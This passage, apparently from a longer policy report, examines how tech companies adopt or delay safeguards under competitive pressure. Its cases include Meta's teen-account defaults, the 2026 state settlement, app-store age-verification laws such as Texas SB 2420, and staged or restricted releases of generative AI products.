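Apple never launched the feature, so the case can't show how many customers would have left for a competitor. It suggests that where a safeguard runs can matter more than what it reveals. PhotoDNA checked pictures that customers had already given to Microsoft, whereas Apple, which advertised privacy, would have checked pictures on customers' own phones. Apple also explained its system in unusual technical detail, which let experts find its weaknesses before launch. A company that disclosed less might have met less opposition.

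Withdrawing the plan also led to lawsuits. A child sued Apple in August 2024 over abuse images that had circulated through iCloud. In December 2024 a woman who had been abused as an infant sued on behalf of a possible class of 2,680 victims, arguing that Apple had designed a safeguard and then failed to use it. West Virginia's attorney general brought a similar case in February 2026. Plaintiffs have less evidence to use against a company that never designs such a system. If these suits succeed, they may push companies towards scanning, but they could also lead companies to keep unfinished safeguards secret.

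### Nudity warnings

Apple announced a second feature, Communication Safety, on the same day in 2021 and went on to release it. It uses a classifier on a child's phone to recognise nudity in messages. It blurs the picture, warns the child and offers help, but reports nothing to Apple or the police. Apple had also planned to tell parents when a child under 13 viewed or sent such a picture, but dropped this after critics warned that the alert could endanger some children, including gay and transgender children with hostile parents.

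Apple's nudity warning launched in December 2021 for families that turned it on, and in 2023 Apple made it the default for children under 13. Instagram announced a similar filter in April 2024, and Google announced one for its Messages app that October, both on by default for users under 18. Rivals thus copied the warning within about three years, but not Apple's image matching.

The warning was easier to copy because the child decides what to do and the picture stays on the phone. It works in encrypted chats, and no government can use it to generate police reports without redesigning it. The same features make it less protective, because an adult who asks a child for pictures can persuade the child to ignore the warning, and nobody else is alerted.

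Instagram could have acted sooner. *Instagram head pressed on lengthy delay to launch teen safety features* (Perez, 2026) reports that prosecutors asked Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, about an email chain from August 2018, nearly six years before the filter appeared. Young users had reason to want the filter. In a survey by Meta, nearly one in five Instagram users aged 13 to 15 said they had seen nudity or sexual images they did not want to see, according to a court filing that Rozen describes for Reuters in *Meta lawsuit*.

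### What Meta expected private accounts to cost

Court cases have also revealed a company's own forecast of the users it would lose, which the rest of the evidence lacks. Making a teenager's account private protects the teenager, because strangers cannot see their posts or message them freely. It also slows the network's growth, because other people have less to look at and fewer people to follow.

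By 2020 Instagram's growth team had concluded that making teenagers' accounts private by default would lose the app 1.5 million monthly active teens a year, according to a Tech Oversight Project (2025) summary of unsealed filings. The group campaigns against large technology companies. School districts suing Meta cite the figure in a brief and say this expected loss was the underlying reason for not making the change. Meta replied that the brief relied on "cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions".

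The number has limits because it is a forecast, opposing lawyers selected it, and nobody can turn it into a percentage without the total number of teenage users. But if the company believed the forecast, the fear of losing users delayed the safeguard even if the forecast was wrong.

Earlier reporting supports the account of an internal dispute. A person familiar with the matter told the Anchorage Daily News, in *As Meta chased younger users for Facebook and Instagram* (2023), that leaders of the growth team had resisted private accounts because they would hurt the platform's metrics. The two sides compromised on a sign-up screen that preselected the private option but kept the public one easy to choose. Meta's spokesperson said that eight out of ten young people accepted the private setting in tests. That result supports the compromise, but it also weakens the case for the delay, since most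 teenagers evidently had no strong wish to be public. In February 2026 Senator Britt's office (2026) published a letter asking Meta which teams were responsible for holding the feature back.

Evidence about Take a Break, a smaller tool that reminds people to stop scrolling, supports the same conclusion. Jurors in a 2026 trial saw internal documents that put its take-up at 1.8%, and that of Quiet Mode, which silences notifications at night, at 8.7%, according to the Australian broadcaster SBS. Meta's director of product design at Instagram conceded that the company "knew adoption rates would be lower" for tools that were off by default. A former Meta data scientist testified that the company had rejected a proposal to turn the reminder on for everyone because of its effect on core metrics, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in*. The title's figure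 and the 1.8% probably cover different groups, but both show that very few people used the tool. A company can truthfully announce an opt-in feature like this and gain credit for it while losing almost no screen time.

### Teen defaults and the UK Children's Code

Fortune (2026) notes that Meta made the reminder a default in 2024, when it introduced Teen Accounts on Instagram. These accounts are private and limit messages and sensitive content, and Meta applies them to every user it believes to be under 18. In April 2025 the company said that 97% of 13- to 15-year-olds had kept the settings, but users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen them, so the figure is weak evidence of what those teenagers wanted.

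It is also weak evidence of how well the protections work. In 2025, former Meta engineer Arturo Béjar and several research and campaign groups tested 47 of Instagram's safety features for teenagers. They judged that 30 were ineffective or no longer available and that only eight worked fully. Meta called the report misleading.

Instagram's rivals had been moving in the same direction:

| Date | Service | Default for teenagers |
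|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | TikTok | Private accounts for ages 13 to 15 |
| July 2021 | Instagram | Private option pre-selected for new users under 16 |
| August 2021 | YouTube | Most private upload setting and no autoplay for ages 13 to 17 |
| March 2023 | TikTok | One-hour daily limit, which users aged 13 to 17 can extend with a passcode |
| September 2024 | Instagram | Teen Accounts for under-18s |
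| August 2025 | YouTube | Age estimation in the United States, to apply teen settings to users who claim to be adults |

Snapchat had less to change, because it was built around messages between friends and by default lets only friends and phone contacts reach a user. In 2022 it added a tool that shows parents whom their children are talking to.

The first three changes all came in the months before a legal deadline, so they aren't necessarily a case of rivals copying one another. The UK's Children's Code, issued by the country's data protection regulator, took effect in September 2020 and gave companies a year to comply. It applies to online services that children are likely to use, and one of its 15 standards requires settings to be "high privacy" by default unless there is a compelling reason for something else. Steve Wood, a former deputy head of that regulator, counted 128 child-safety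 and privacy changes at Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap between 2017 and 2024, including 42 in 2021, the most in any year.

Wood had helped run the regulator whose work the count assesses, and American politicians were pressing the same companies at the time. Still, the timing makes the code a better explanation than imitation. The companies also applied most of these defaults well beyond Britain. Embarrassment may account for this Brussels effect, since a company would have struggled to justify giving British children more privacy than American ones.

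A default setting can be widely adopted and still have little effect. Internal documents quoted in Kentucky's lawsuit against TikTok showed that in tests, the app's one-hour limit cut teenagers' average use from 108.5 minutes a day to 107. TikTok said the lawsuit quoted it misleadingly. Teenagers can continue past the limit by entering a passcode, which is enough to stop only those who already wanted to stop. Counting which rivals have a time limit would therefore group this one with limits that only a parent can lift.

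### Australia's under-16 rule

Australia has banned under-16s from holding accounts on large social media services, rather than letting companies choose default settings for them. Since December 10, 2025, these services have had to take reasonable steps to enforce the ban or risk fines of up to A$49.5 million. Children and parents face no penalty. The ban covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, Snapchat, YouTube, X, Reddit, Kick and Twitch.

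The services had shut or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-January 2026. Some children had several accounts or opened new ones, so the total is not a count of children. But it shows that the companies could identify many young users once they had to.

The dispute over YouTube shows how much rivals care about equal treatment. The government had at first planned to exempt YouTube as an educational service. Meta, TikTok and Snap objected, the online safety regulator also advised against an exemption, and in July 2025 the government included YouTube. The three companies disliked the ban, but they disliked the prospect of losing young users to a competitor more. Young users could still move to messaging services and games, which the ban doesn't cover, and downloads of smaller social apps such as Yope rose when it began.

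### The American verdicts and the Meta settlement

The United States has no comparable national law, so courts have set most of the rules there. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a young woman who had used their services since childhood. In May, Snap, YouTube and TikTok settled a school district's lawsuit on undisclosed terms, leaving about 1,200 districts' cases pending, according to The Next Web's *Snap, YouTube, and TikTok settle school addiction lawsuit* (2026). In August, New Mexico won a judgment of nearly $1 billion against Meta in a child safety case, according to the privacy group EPIC. A later $25 billion judgment for the state came in a separate case about data privacy.

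On August 26, 2026, in the second week of a federal trial, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. The states had accused it of misleading the public about features that encourage compulsive use and of illegally collecting data from children under 13. Meta denied this. The judge approved the agreement within hours, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*.

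The agreement binds Meta only in the participating states and territories. Texas settled separately for about $1 billion, while New Mexico and Florida did not join. The agreement does not end lawsuits by families and school districts, and PPC Land explains in *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) that it creates no standard of care in other jurisdictions. The reported totals differ mainly because some outlets, including JURIST in *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026), count the Texas settlement.

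Its main limits depend on what Meta's competitors do:

| Term | Meta alone | If Snap, TikTok and YouTube take on equivalent duties |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | Two hours across Facebook and Instagram | One hour on each, two hours in total |
| Night block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| Length of these duties | Five years | The full ten-year term |
| Payments to states | About $12.2 billion | Up to $17.2 billion, if rivals also pay |

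Only a parent can lift the daily limit or the night block. Messaging stays available, and so do videos of at least 22 minutes, which don't count towards the two hours. Meta must also hide like counts, mute most notifications during school hours and submit to an independent auditor. If it has not assessed a new user's age within 14 days, it must treat that user as a teenager. Most of the product changes are due by late February 2027, so nobody can yet measure their effect on use.

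The guaranteed instalments come to about $1.17 billion a year, less than 2% of Meta's annual profit at the latest quarterly rate reported by NPR. Lost screen time may cost the company more, which would explain why Meta wants its competitors to adopt the same safeguards. Meta's announcement, *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026), says that teenagers restricted on one app "simply move to another". OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (2026) quotes Meta's chief legal officer as saying that the framework "will only work if all our peers join us".

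A research letter in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* gives that argument some support. As Spangler (2026) reports in *TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat need to sign on to teen-use deal by Meta*, Lauren Hale and colleagues applied the settlement's rules to past records of teenagers' phone use. Meta's apps accounted for only 19.7% of the time spent on five large platforms:

| Rule | Meta's apps only | All five platforms |
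|---|---|---|
| Teenagers who would reach the two-hour limit | 7.7% | 63.1% |
| Use prevented on heavy-use days | 58 minutes | 120 minutes |
| Use prevented on very late nights | 10 minutes | 37 minutes |

These figures show how much use happens outside Meta's apps, and Hale calls them an upper bound on the number of teenagers affected. They do not show that anyone would switch, because the records predate the limits. The second column also seems to assume a single two-hour allowance shared across all five platforms. The settlement would not create one even if every rival joined, so a teenager could still spend five hours a day by using each app for an hour.

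Meta's terms for its rivals go beyond safety. The states receive the last $5 billion only if the most profitable competitors, in practice YouTube and TikTok, also accept matching financial obligations. Unlike equal limits, which would reduce displacement, matching payments would not protect children. That part of the deal fits the theory of raising rivals' costs, although the states, which stand to collect the money, had their own reasons to agree. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, found no precedent for a company paying state officials a bounty to impose rules on its competitors.

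TikTok reached its own settlement with Alabama in September 2026. It will pay the state $116.2 million, plus another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general also settle. Keller finds that the agreement borrows some of Meta's wording but makes much weaker commitments, so it probably doesn't impose the equivalent duties that would trigger tighter limits on Meta. Because Alabama joined both settlements, it stands to gain if TikTok accepts Meta's standard, but also if other states settle on TikTok's terms.

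## App stores as enforcers, and the laws on age checks

Meta had to negotiate with dozens of states to get a settlement that might one day bind its competitors. Apple and Google can bind every competing app in their stores by changing a rule, so a user who dislikes a safeguard cannot find a rival app there without it.

In the earlier example of a firm that adds a safeguard alone, 20 users left because of the friction, five joined, and the firm ended up 200 worse off. Suppose 15 of the 20 moved to a rival and the other five stopped using that kind of app. If the store imposes the safeguard on everyone, the firm loses only those five. It no longer attracts anyone by being safer, but its loss falls to 100, and its rivals face much the same loss.

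An app store's rule works only inside the store, and only if the store enforces it. Users can still go to a website or another store, and the store's owner may treat its own services differently, as Apple did with its tracking prompt.

### Review, removal and age ratings

Apple checks every app and update before publishing it, using software and human reviewers. It says it reviewed more than 7.7 million submissions in 2024 and rejected over 1.9 million, or about a quarter. Google also checks apps before publication and says that in 2024 it blocked 2.36 million that broke its rules. These totals are a poor measure of safety, because stores also reject apps that crash or break payment rules, and one app can fail several times.

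Either company can also remove an app after publication. Removal stops new downloads but usually leaves existing copies working. Removal can still push a developer to change its product, as Tumblr's ban on adult content suggests.

Both stores also displayed age ratings before any American state required them. Apple bases its ratings on a questionnaire the developer fills in. Google uses developers' answers and a system run by the International Age Rating Coalition, a group of ratings bodies. In July 2025 Apple announced new 13+, 16+ and 18+ categories, according to PPC Land's *Apple activates Texas SB 2420 age rules for App Store* (2026). These ratings have the same weakness as privacy labels, because they depend on developers describing their own products honestly.

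### Apps that undress people

Apps that use AI to turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude are a good test of store enforcement. Google's rules specifically prohibit apps that claim to undress people, and Apple's prohibit overtly sexual material. Yet in January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a research group critical of large technology companies, found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's, including 38 in both, that could make a clothed woman appear naked or nearly naked. The researchers tested the apps on AI-generated pictures of women.

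Apple told CNBC that it had removed 28 of the apps, and Google said it had suspended several. Two of the 28 returned after their developers submitted new versions. Apple had also removed similar apps in 2024 after the news site 404 Media alerted it. In both cases, outsiders found apps that Apple's own review had missed.

The analytics company AppMagic estimates that the apps together had about 705 million downloads and $117 million in revenue. The download figure greatly overstates the abuse, because many of the apps were general face-swapping or video tools that people also used for other things. This may also explain how they passed review, since a reviewer who tries only the advertised features may never ask the app to undress anyone.

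Both stores take a commission on many in-app payments. If customers paid the full $117 million through the stores at rates of 15% to 30%, Apple and Google earned $18 million to $35 million between them. That is trivial for companies of their size, so they more likely failed to detect the offending apps than kept them for the money. The researchers searched for offending apps, so we can't tell from their count how many others the stores kept out.

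The stores treated a much larger service more leniently. In January 2026, three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and its chatbot Grok over sexualised images of real people, but both apps stayed in the stores. Grok had many other uses, and X soon restricted the feature, so the case differs from an app built to undress people. But Apple removed the Tumblr app in 2018 over illegal images on part of the service.

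Uneven enforcement brings back the market disadvantage that a store rule should remove. A photo app that blocks fake nudes can lose customers to a rival in the same store that ignores the rule and quietly allows them.

### Other app stores on the iPhone

Since March 2024 the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest online platforms, has required Apple to let other companies run app stores on iPhones. Apple still checks every app in those stores for malware and confirms that it works as described, a process called notarisation, but Apple cannot apply all of its own store's content rules to them.

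In February 2025 an alternative store, AltStore PAL, began offering Hot Tub, an app for watching pornography. AltStore advertised it as approved by Apple because it had passed notarisation. Apple, which had always kept such apps out of its own store, said it was deeply concerned about the risk to children and that EU law left it no choice but to allow the app. That September, Apple cited pornography apps among its reasons for wanting the law repealed.

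Apple has a point, because developers can avoid a store's content rules once they can reach the same phones through another store. But Hot Tub probably added little danger, because the iPhone's browser already opens pornography sites and parents can block other app stores on a child's phone. Apple also has a commercial reason to object, since it keeps more control over payments when developers can't use another store.

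There is little sign so far that users are leaving for less careful stores. One alternative, Setapp Mobile, closed in February 2026, and its owner blamed Apple's complex and changing business terms. Those terms, and the extra steps needed to install another store, also discourage switching, so the lack of switching does not show that people prefer Apple's stricter rules.

### Verified developers on Android

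Google has long let Android users install apps from other stores or directly from websites. In August 2025 it announced that developers would have to prove their identity and register their apps before people could install those apps normally on most Android phones, even from outside Google's store. The requirement was to start in September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, and in other countries from 2027. Google said it had found over 50 times more malware in apps from the open internet than in its own store.

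F-Droid, a volunteer-run store for open-source apps, said Google's plan would end its project because it could not make independent developers register with Google. Google later promised simpler accounts for students and hobbyists and a way for experienced users to install unverified apps after a series of warnings.

The plan, prompted by malware, brings Google somewhat closer to Apple. Google would check who made an app but not review its content, so a verified developer could still offer an undressing app on a website. Identification would mainly make it harder for a banned developer to return under a new name. Meanwhile, competition law has forced Apple to loosen its control in Europe, which brings it closer to Google.

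### The first app-store age laws

Since November 2023 Meta has asked Congress to make app stores get a parent's approval before a young teenager downloads an app. Several states have passed laws based on this idea:

| State | Law | Main duty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | SB 142, signed in March 2025 | Stores verify ages and get parental consent | Due to start in May 2026, but enforcement delayed after a lawsuit |
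| Texas | SB 2420, signed in May 2025 | Same | In force since June 4, 2026, during an appeal |
| Louisiana | HB 570, passed in 2025 | Same | Moved from July 2026 to 2027 |
| California | AB 1043, passed in September 2025 | Operating systems collect a stated age and pass an age band to apps | Starts on January 1, 2027 |
| Alabama | HB 161, passed in February 2026 | Stores verify ages and get parental consent | Starts on January 1, 2027, unless a court blocks it |

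Loeb & Loeb's *App Store Age Verification Laws Trigger New Federal and State Children's Privacy* (2025) lists the start dates first announced for the laws in Texas, Utah, Louisiana and California. Sellers's *A court is weighing whether Texas can require age checks* (2026) reports the delays in Utah and Louisiana. California's law is much less strict than the others because it accepts the age the account holder gives and does not require a parent's consent.

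Technology companies have taken opposite sides. *Apple and Google's trade group sued Marshall over Meta-backed app store law* (Everett, 2026) reports that Meta, X and Snap wrote to Alabama's lawmakers in support of the state's bill, while Apple and Google fought it. In Texas, Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, reportedly phoned Governor Greg Abbott to ask him to veto the state's bill, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple says Texas App Store age assurance rules start tomorrow* (2026).

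Meta's side argues that parents should have to prove a child's age and give consent in one place rather than in every app. The app store is convenient for this because it already holds accounts and, often, payment details. A store check would also cover every social media app, so none of them could gain by having laxer checks.

Apple objects that it would have to collect sensitive information from people who only want a weather forecast or sports scores. Cook would rather parents state a child's age when they set up the account. Google also warns that central checks create privacy risks and protect children poorly. Each side has a reasonable argument for giving most of the work to the other.

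### Apple's voluntary age-range tool

In February 2025, while Utah's legislature was considering its bill, Apple announced a tool that would let apps request a user's age range without receiving a date of birth. The parent of a child in a family group can choose to always share the range, never share it or decide each time. Later versions also report how the age was established, for example by credit card or identity document.

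The timing suggests that Apple may have been trying to prevent a stricter law, and 9to5Mac thought it was no coincidence. If so, Apple failed in Utah, Texas and Louisiana. California's law is closer to Apple's approach.

Except in places with their own rules, sharing an age range is optional, and the range is often based on what the user or parent has said. The tool protects privacy well, but a teenager can defeat it by lying about their age or declining to share it.

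Apple's optional tool is available worldwide, but its compulsory checks apply only in some regions. Help Net Security's *Apple blocks 18+ app downloads in select markets* describes separate requirements in Brazil and plans for new accounts in Utah and Louisiana. Apple has extended the tool more readily than the checks, which create friction, as one would expect for software that is easy to vary by region.

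### What Texas requires

Texas requires every app store to place people in one of four age groups: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. The store must use a "commercially reasonable" method to verify the age group. It must also link each minor's account to a parent's and check that the parent is an adult with legal authority over the child.

The parent must approve every download and purchase separately. The law bans "blanket consent", according to *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Paxton* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, 2025), so even a parent who trusts a 17-year-old must approve each new app. A store can face a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation.

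Developers must also assign an age rating to each app and in-app purchase, explain the rating, act on the age and consent information they receive, and report significant changes. After such a change, a minor needs a parent's consent again to keep using the app.

Apple applies the rules to accounts created in Texas since June 4, 2026. Adults can confirm their age with a credit card or by scanning a government identity document, according to Thurrott's *Apple Now Makes Age Verification Mandatory for Using the App Store* (2026). Under-18s must join a family group, and Apple turns on its purchase-approval feature, which parents cannot turn off. Existing accounts are unaffected, so many teenagers can avoid the checks for now by keeping their current ones.

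### The case against the Texas law

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that includes Apple, Google and Amazon, sued in October 2025. The advocacy group Students Engaged in Advancing Texas sued separately. Judge Robert Pitman temporarily blocked the law in both cases on December 23, nine days before it was due to take effect.

Pitman compared the law to making a bookstore check every customer's age at the door. The law restricts nearly all apps, including newspapers, books and educational courses, without evidence that each is harmful. Because it exempts some apps, such as those that give direct access to emergency services, Pitman thought the restriction depended on an app's content. Texas therefore had to show that it had chosen the least restrictive way to serve a compelling purpose, and Pitman found that it probably could not.

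The district court also found gaps and vague terms. Minors could still find the same material through a phone's preinstalled browser. Developers had little guidance on how to rate an app or when a new feature would count as a "material change" requiring fresh consent. Google warned that developers might delay safety updates if each one meant asking millions of parents for permission again.

On May 28, 2026, the Fifth Circuit, the regional appeals court, temporarily lifted the block on the Texas law in an unexplained two-paragraph order, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fifth Circuit Lifts Block on Texas Age Requirements for Apps* (2026). The law professor Goldman, in *Fifth Circuit Keeps Doing Fifth Circuit Things*, criticised the court for changing the law's status without giving reasons that anyone could challenge.

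The judges gave their reasons in *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas v. Paxton* (Fifth Circuit, 2026) on June 4, the day Apple began its checks. They compared downloading an app to making a contract, because users accept terms of service and often provide their data in exchange for "free" apps. If the law regulates speech at all, they wrote, it regulates commercial speech, which has less constitutional protection. Texas would then need to show only a reasonable fit between its rules and the protection of children, and the judges thought it probably had.

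The disagreement depends mainly on whether downloading an app is more like entering a bookstore or signing a contract. Downloading a newspaper app and agreeing to its terms is like both. The contract argument is strongest for apps that collect children's data or sell things to children, and weaker for a free dictionary that does neither. The law treats these apps alike, so its breadth is harder to defend than the basic idea of asking parents about risky purchases.

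The Fifth Circuit also thought Pitman's order protected too many companies. It wrote that a court could shield at most the plaintiffs and identified CCIA members. That narrower order could exempt the stores of Apple, Google and Amazon while leaving smaller competitors bound by the law, which would then no longer be a legal minimum for the whole market.

On July 6 the Supreme Court declined to restore the block. *Supreme Court won't block Texas app-store age check* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Justice Samuel Alito issued the refusals in one-sentence orders. The orders did not decide whether the law was constitutional. The Fifth Circuit heard the appeal on August 4, when a lawyer for Texas compared app stores to shopping malls. The appeal was apparently still undecided on October 28, because a press release from that day, *CCIA Files Lawsuit Arguing Alabama's App Store Law Likely Violates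 First Amendment* (Jones, 2026), mentions the order that overrode the Texas injunction but no later ruling.

### Privacy and parental choice

In Texas, Apple accepts a credit card in place of government identification, and existing accounts need no new check, so CCIA overstates the effect there when it says the laws would force all internet users to show government identification. But adults without a credit card may have to provide more sensitive documents, and checking who has legal authority over a child may require still more personal information. A store that collects these records also gives thieves a target.

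The age-band design reduces the risk from apps, because a game can check whether a player is under 13 without collecting an identity document. It does less to reduce the risk from the app store, which may need stronger evidence to establish the player's age band.

Some conservatives object that the law intrudes on parents. MediaPost's *App Store Restrictions Violate Parental Rights, Conservative Group Argues* (2026) reports that Patriot Voices made this argument to the Supreme Court. The objection has some merit because the approval setting is compulsory. The law gives cautious parents another tool, but it takes a choice away from parents who want to give an older teenager more freedom.

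Virginia lawmakers have decided to wait. In November 2026, members of a state commission worried that children would bypass the stores and that stored data would create privacy and security risks. They also thought a law would be premature because nobody had yet developed a safe and workable way to verify ages. The commission made no specific recommendation for the year, according to All Virginia News' *Va. lawmakers consider digital protections for children as app store accountability debate* (2026). Alabama is moving faster, and its law will start while the attorney general is still asking the public how stores should verify ages. The deadline for replies is January 8, 2027, a week after the law starts.

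### What the law copied and who pays

Texas turned some voluntary safeguards into duties and added stronger ones:

| Feature | Voluntary version | What Texas added | Who bears most of the new cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age ratings | Stores displayed ratings based on developers' answers | Ratings in four legal age groups, with reasons, for apps and in-app purchases | Developers |
| Account age | Users or parents usually stated it | Stores must verify it | Stores and new adult users |
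| Parental approval | Families could turn on approval requests | A parent must approve every download by a minor | Parents, teenagers and stores |
| Age information for apps | Families could choose to share an age range | Stores must share age and consent information | Stores, and developers who must use it |

The ratings were closest to an existing industry norm. Compulsory age verification and separate consent for every download went well beyond what either store had done voluntarily.

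The law also moved compliance costs from one group of companies to another. Social media companies can now use age information that Apple or Google must collect, instead of checking ages themselves. The maker of a weather app also takes on duties, even though lawmakers were worried mostly about other kinds of apps. Meta's support for the law fits the theory of raising rivals' costs, but Meta may simply want help with a difficult problem. California's law is similarly hard to interpret, because Meta supported it too and it gives Apple and Google the same job of collecting ages.

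Meta still has some responsibility when an app store checks ages. If the store tells Meta that an Instagram user is under 13, Meta can no longer plausibly say it did not know, and federal privacy law limits what it may collect from that child. Meta may therefore lose some users, though it saves the expense of checking their ages itself. Competing social apps in the same store would receive similar information, so Meta would have less reason to fear losing those children to a rival that had not asked their ages.

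## Launches of generative AI products with and without safeguards

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or video on request. Its makers can put it on a website or publish it as a free download, so Apple and Google can't make every competitor adopt the same safeguard. Several times since 2019, one company has withheld or restricted such a product while someone else offered a similar one with fewer limits:

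| Product | Careful company | Less restricted rival | Gap | What the careful company did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text generator | OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2, February 2019 | Two students published a copy, August 2019 | 6 months | Released the full model in November 2019 |
| Chatbot | Google showed LaMDA but did not release it, May 2021 | OpenAI released ChatGPT, November 2022 | 18 months | Opened its own chatbot, Bard, in March 2023 |
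| Image generator | OpenAI put DALL-E 2 behind a waitlist, April 2022 | Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | 4½ months | Ended the waitlist five weeks later |
| Voice cloning | Microsoft described VALL-E but kept it, January 2023 | ElevenLabs opened its tool to the public, January 2023 | Under a month | Kept the next version for research too |
| Video of real people | OpenAI required consent in Sora 2, September 2025 | xAI had released Grok's video tool, August 2025 | Rival was 2 months earlier | Added limits, then closed the app in 2026 |

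These products also differed in price, quality and ease of access, so a rival's larger audience is weak evidence that users were avoiding a safeguard.

### GPT-2's staged release

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that continues any text a user gives it. OpenAI published only the smallest of four versions. It held back the largest, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), because it feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model on November 5, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

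In August, two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had already published their own model of the same size as the full model. They estimated that training it cost about $50,000, which many companies and governments could easily have afforded.

Delaying the full version of GPT-2 gave OpenAI time to study the risks and build a detector, which recognised that version's writing about 95% of the time. OpenAI lost no customers by waiting, because GPT-2 was not for sale. The case therefore shows that one laboratory can only briefly withhold a model that others can reproduce, but it is weak evidence on whether safeguards put a company at a market disadvantage.

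From June 2020, OpenAI sold access to its next model, GPT-3, through its own servers instead of publishing the model. Developers had to apply for access until November 2021. This arrangement let OpenAI both cut off people who misused the model and charge for every use. Several competitors later sold their best models in the same way, though the revenue alone would have given them enough reason to do so.

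### DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion

DALL-E 2 makes pictures from written descriptions. When OpenAI opened it to a few hundred outsiders in April 2022, the company blocked requests for sexual and violent images and told users not to share realistic faces. It had also filtered many sexual and violent images out of the training data. A safeguard like this can make a product worse even for people who never ask for anything it forbids, because the filter treated pictures of women as sexual more often than pictures of men. OpenAI found that it cut the frequency of the word "woman" in the image captions by 14% and "man" by only 6%, and then adjusted the training to compensate.

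Midjourney, an image generator, opened to the public in July 2022 with some blocked words but no waitlist. In August, Stability AI let anyone download Stable Diffusion and run it on a home computer. The download included a filter for sexual images, but users could disable it with a small change to the code.

OpenAI relaxed its limits soon afterwards. On September 19 it began letting users upload and edit photographs of faces, and on September 28 it ended the waitlist. It credited better filters. Competition probably mattered as well, but the company had been letting in more users since before Stable Diffusion appeared, so the timing doesn't show how much it mattered.

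The usage figures suggest that Stable Diffusion's popularity came more from how it was distributed than from its missing safeguards. DALL-E 2 had over 1.5 million users when its waitlist ended. In October, Stability AI claimed more than 10 million daily users of Stable Diffusion across all channels, but about 1.5 million users for its own website, the part of its business most like DALL-E 2. Most of the rest must have used free copies or other companies' apps, which could exist only because Stability AI had given the model away.

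In November 2022, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0, after removing sexual images from its training data much more aggressively than before. The company and the price stayed the same, which makes this a closer test of how users respond to safeguards. Users complained that the new version drew people badly, and two weeks later Stability AI released version 2.1 with a looser filter. But many of the complaints were about a different change. Stability AI had also replaced the component that interprets written requests, which made the model worse at imitating particular artists and celebrities. Users who disliked version 2.0 could also keep using the old one, an option that a company can take away if it runs its model on its own servers.

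OpenAI loosened its rules again in March 2025, when it added a new image generator to ChatGPT and began allowing many pictures of public figures, who could ask to opt out. OpenAI said that more than 130 million people made over 700 million images in about a week. Many users turned family photographs into cartoons in the style of the Japanese film company Studio Ghibli. This suggests that the surge came more from better pictures and ChatGPT's huge audience than from the freedom to depict politicians.

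### LaMDA and ChatGPT

Google had a capable chatbot well before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It demonstrated LaMDA in May 2021 but did not release it to the public. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that two Google engineers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, had pressed for a release and that executives refused, citing the company's standards for safety and fairness. Both engineers left Google in 2021 and founded Character.AI, a companion chatbot service.

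ChatGPT launched on November 30, 2022, and had a million users within five days. At a staff meeting that December, according to CNBC, Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, said the company had to move more conservatively than a start-up because wrong answers would do its reputation more harm. The model of an entrant under weaker scrutiny is based on the same idea. In February 2023, an advertisement for Google's chatbot Bard contained a mistake about a space telescope, and the value of Google's parent company fell by about $100 billion in a day. The fall fits Dean's reasoning, but investors were also worried that Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, was getting ahead in search, so the mistake alone probably did not cause all of it.

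Google held back LaMDA for commercial reasons as well as for safety. A chatbot cost more to run than an ordinary search and left less room for advertisements, which brought in most of Google's revenue. Outsiders cannot measure how much each motive contributed to the decision.

ChatGPT also launched with safeguards. OpenAI had trained it to refuse many harmful requests, and people still found it useful. Two weeks before ChatGPT's launch, Meta released Galactica, a model for scientific writing, and took it down after three days because it produced convincing nonsense. Google suffered from having no product on the market, which is a much more drastic precaution than releasing a chatbot that sometimes refuses requests.

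Similarly, Anthropic, a smaller AI company, trained the first version of its Claude chatbot in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic later said it had wanted to avoid speeding up AI development, and that it started offering Claude once the gap between it and publicly available models had narrowed. By then, others had released comparable products, so withholding Claude no longer slowed development.

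### Voice cloning

Voice-cloning tools imitate a person's voice from a short recording. Microsoft researchers described VALL-E, which needed three seconds of speech, in January 2023 but did not release it. In 2024 they called its successor purely a research project. OpenAI previewed Voice Engine, which needed 15 seconds, in March 2024 and gave it to a small group of partners, who had to obtain the speaker's consent. A year later OpenAI had still not made the tool generally available. The AI Agent Index, a database of AI products, describes Voice Engine's audio watermarking as in a limited research preview.

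ElevenLabs opened its voice-cloning tool to the public in January 2023. Within days, people were using it to make celebrities appear to read racist texts. The company then limited cloning to paying customers, whom it could trace more easily, and offered a tool to detect audio generated by its software. It later blocked the cloning of some politicians' voices. Investors valued the company at $11 billion in February 2026.

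That valuation doesn't show what a consent check would have cost ElevenLabs. The company sells good synthetic speech in many languages, and much of that business uses ready-made voices. OpenAI also sells ready-made voices, so by limiting Voice Engine it gave up only the riskiest part of the market.

Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organisation, compared consent checks in March 2025 by trying to clone a voice from a publicly available recording. It tested six companies:

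| Company | Consent check for the clone |
|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | User ticks a box |
| Lovo | User ticks a box |
| PlayHT | User ticks a box |
| Speechify | User ticks a box |
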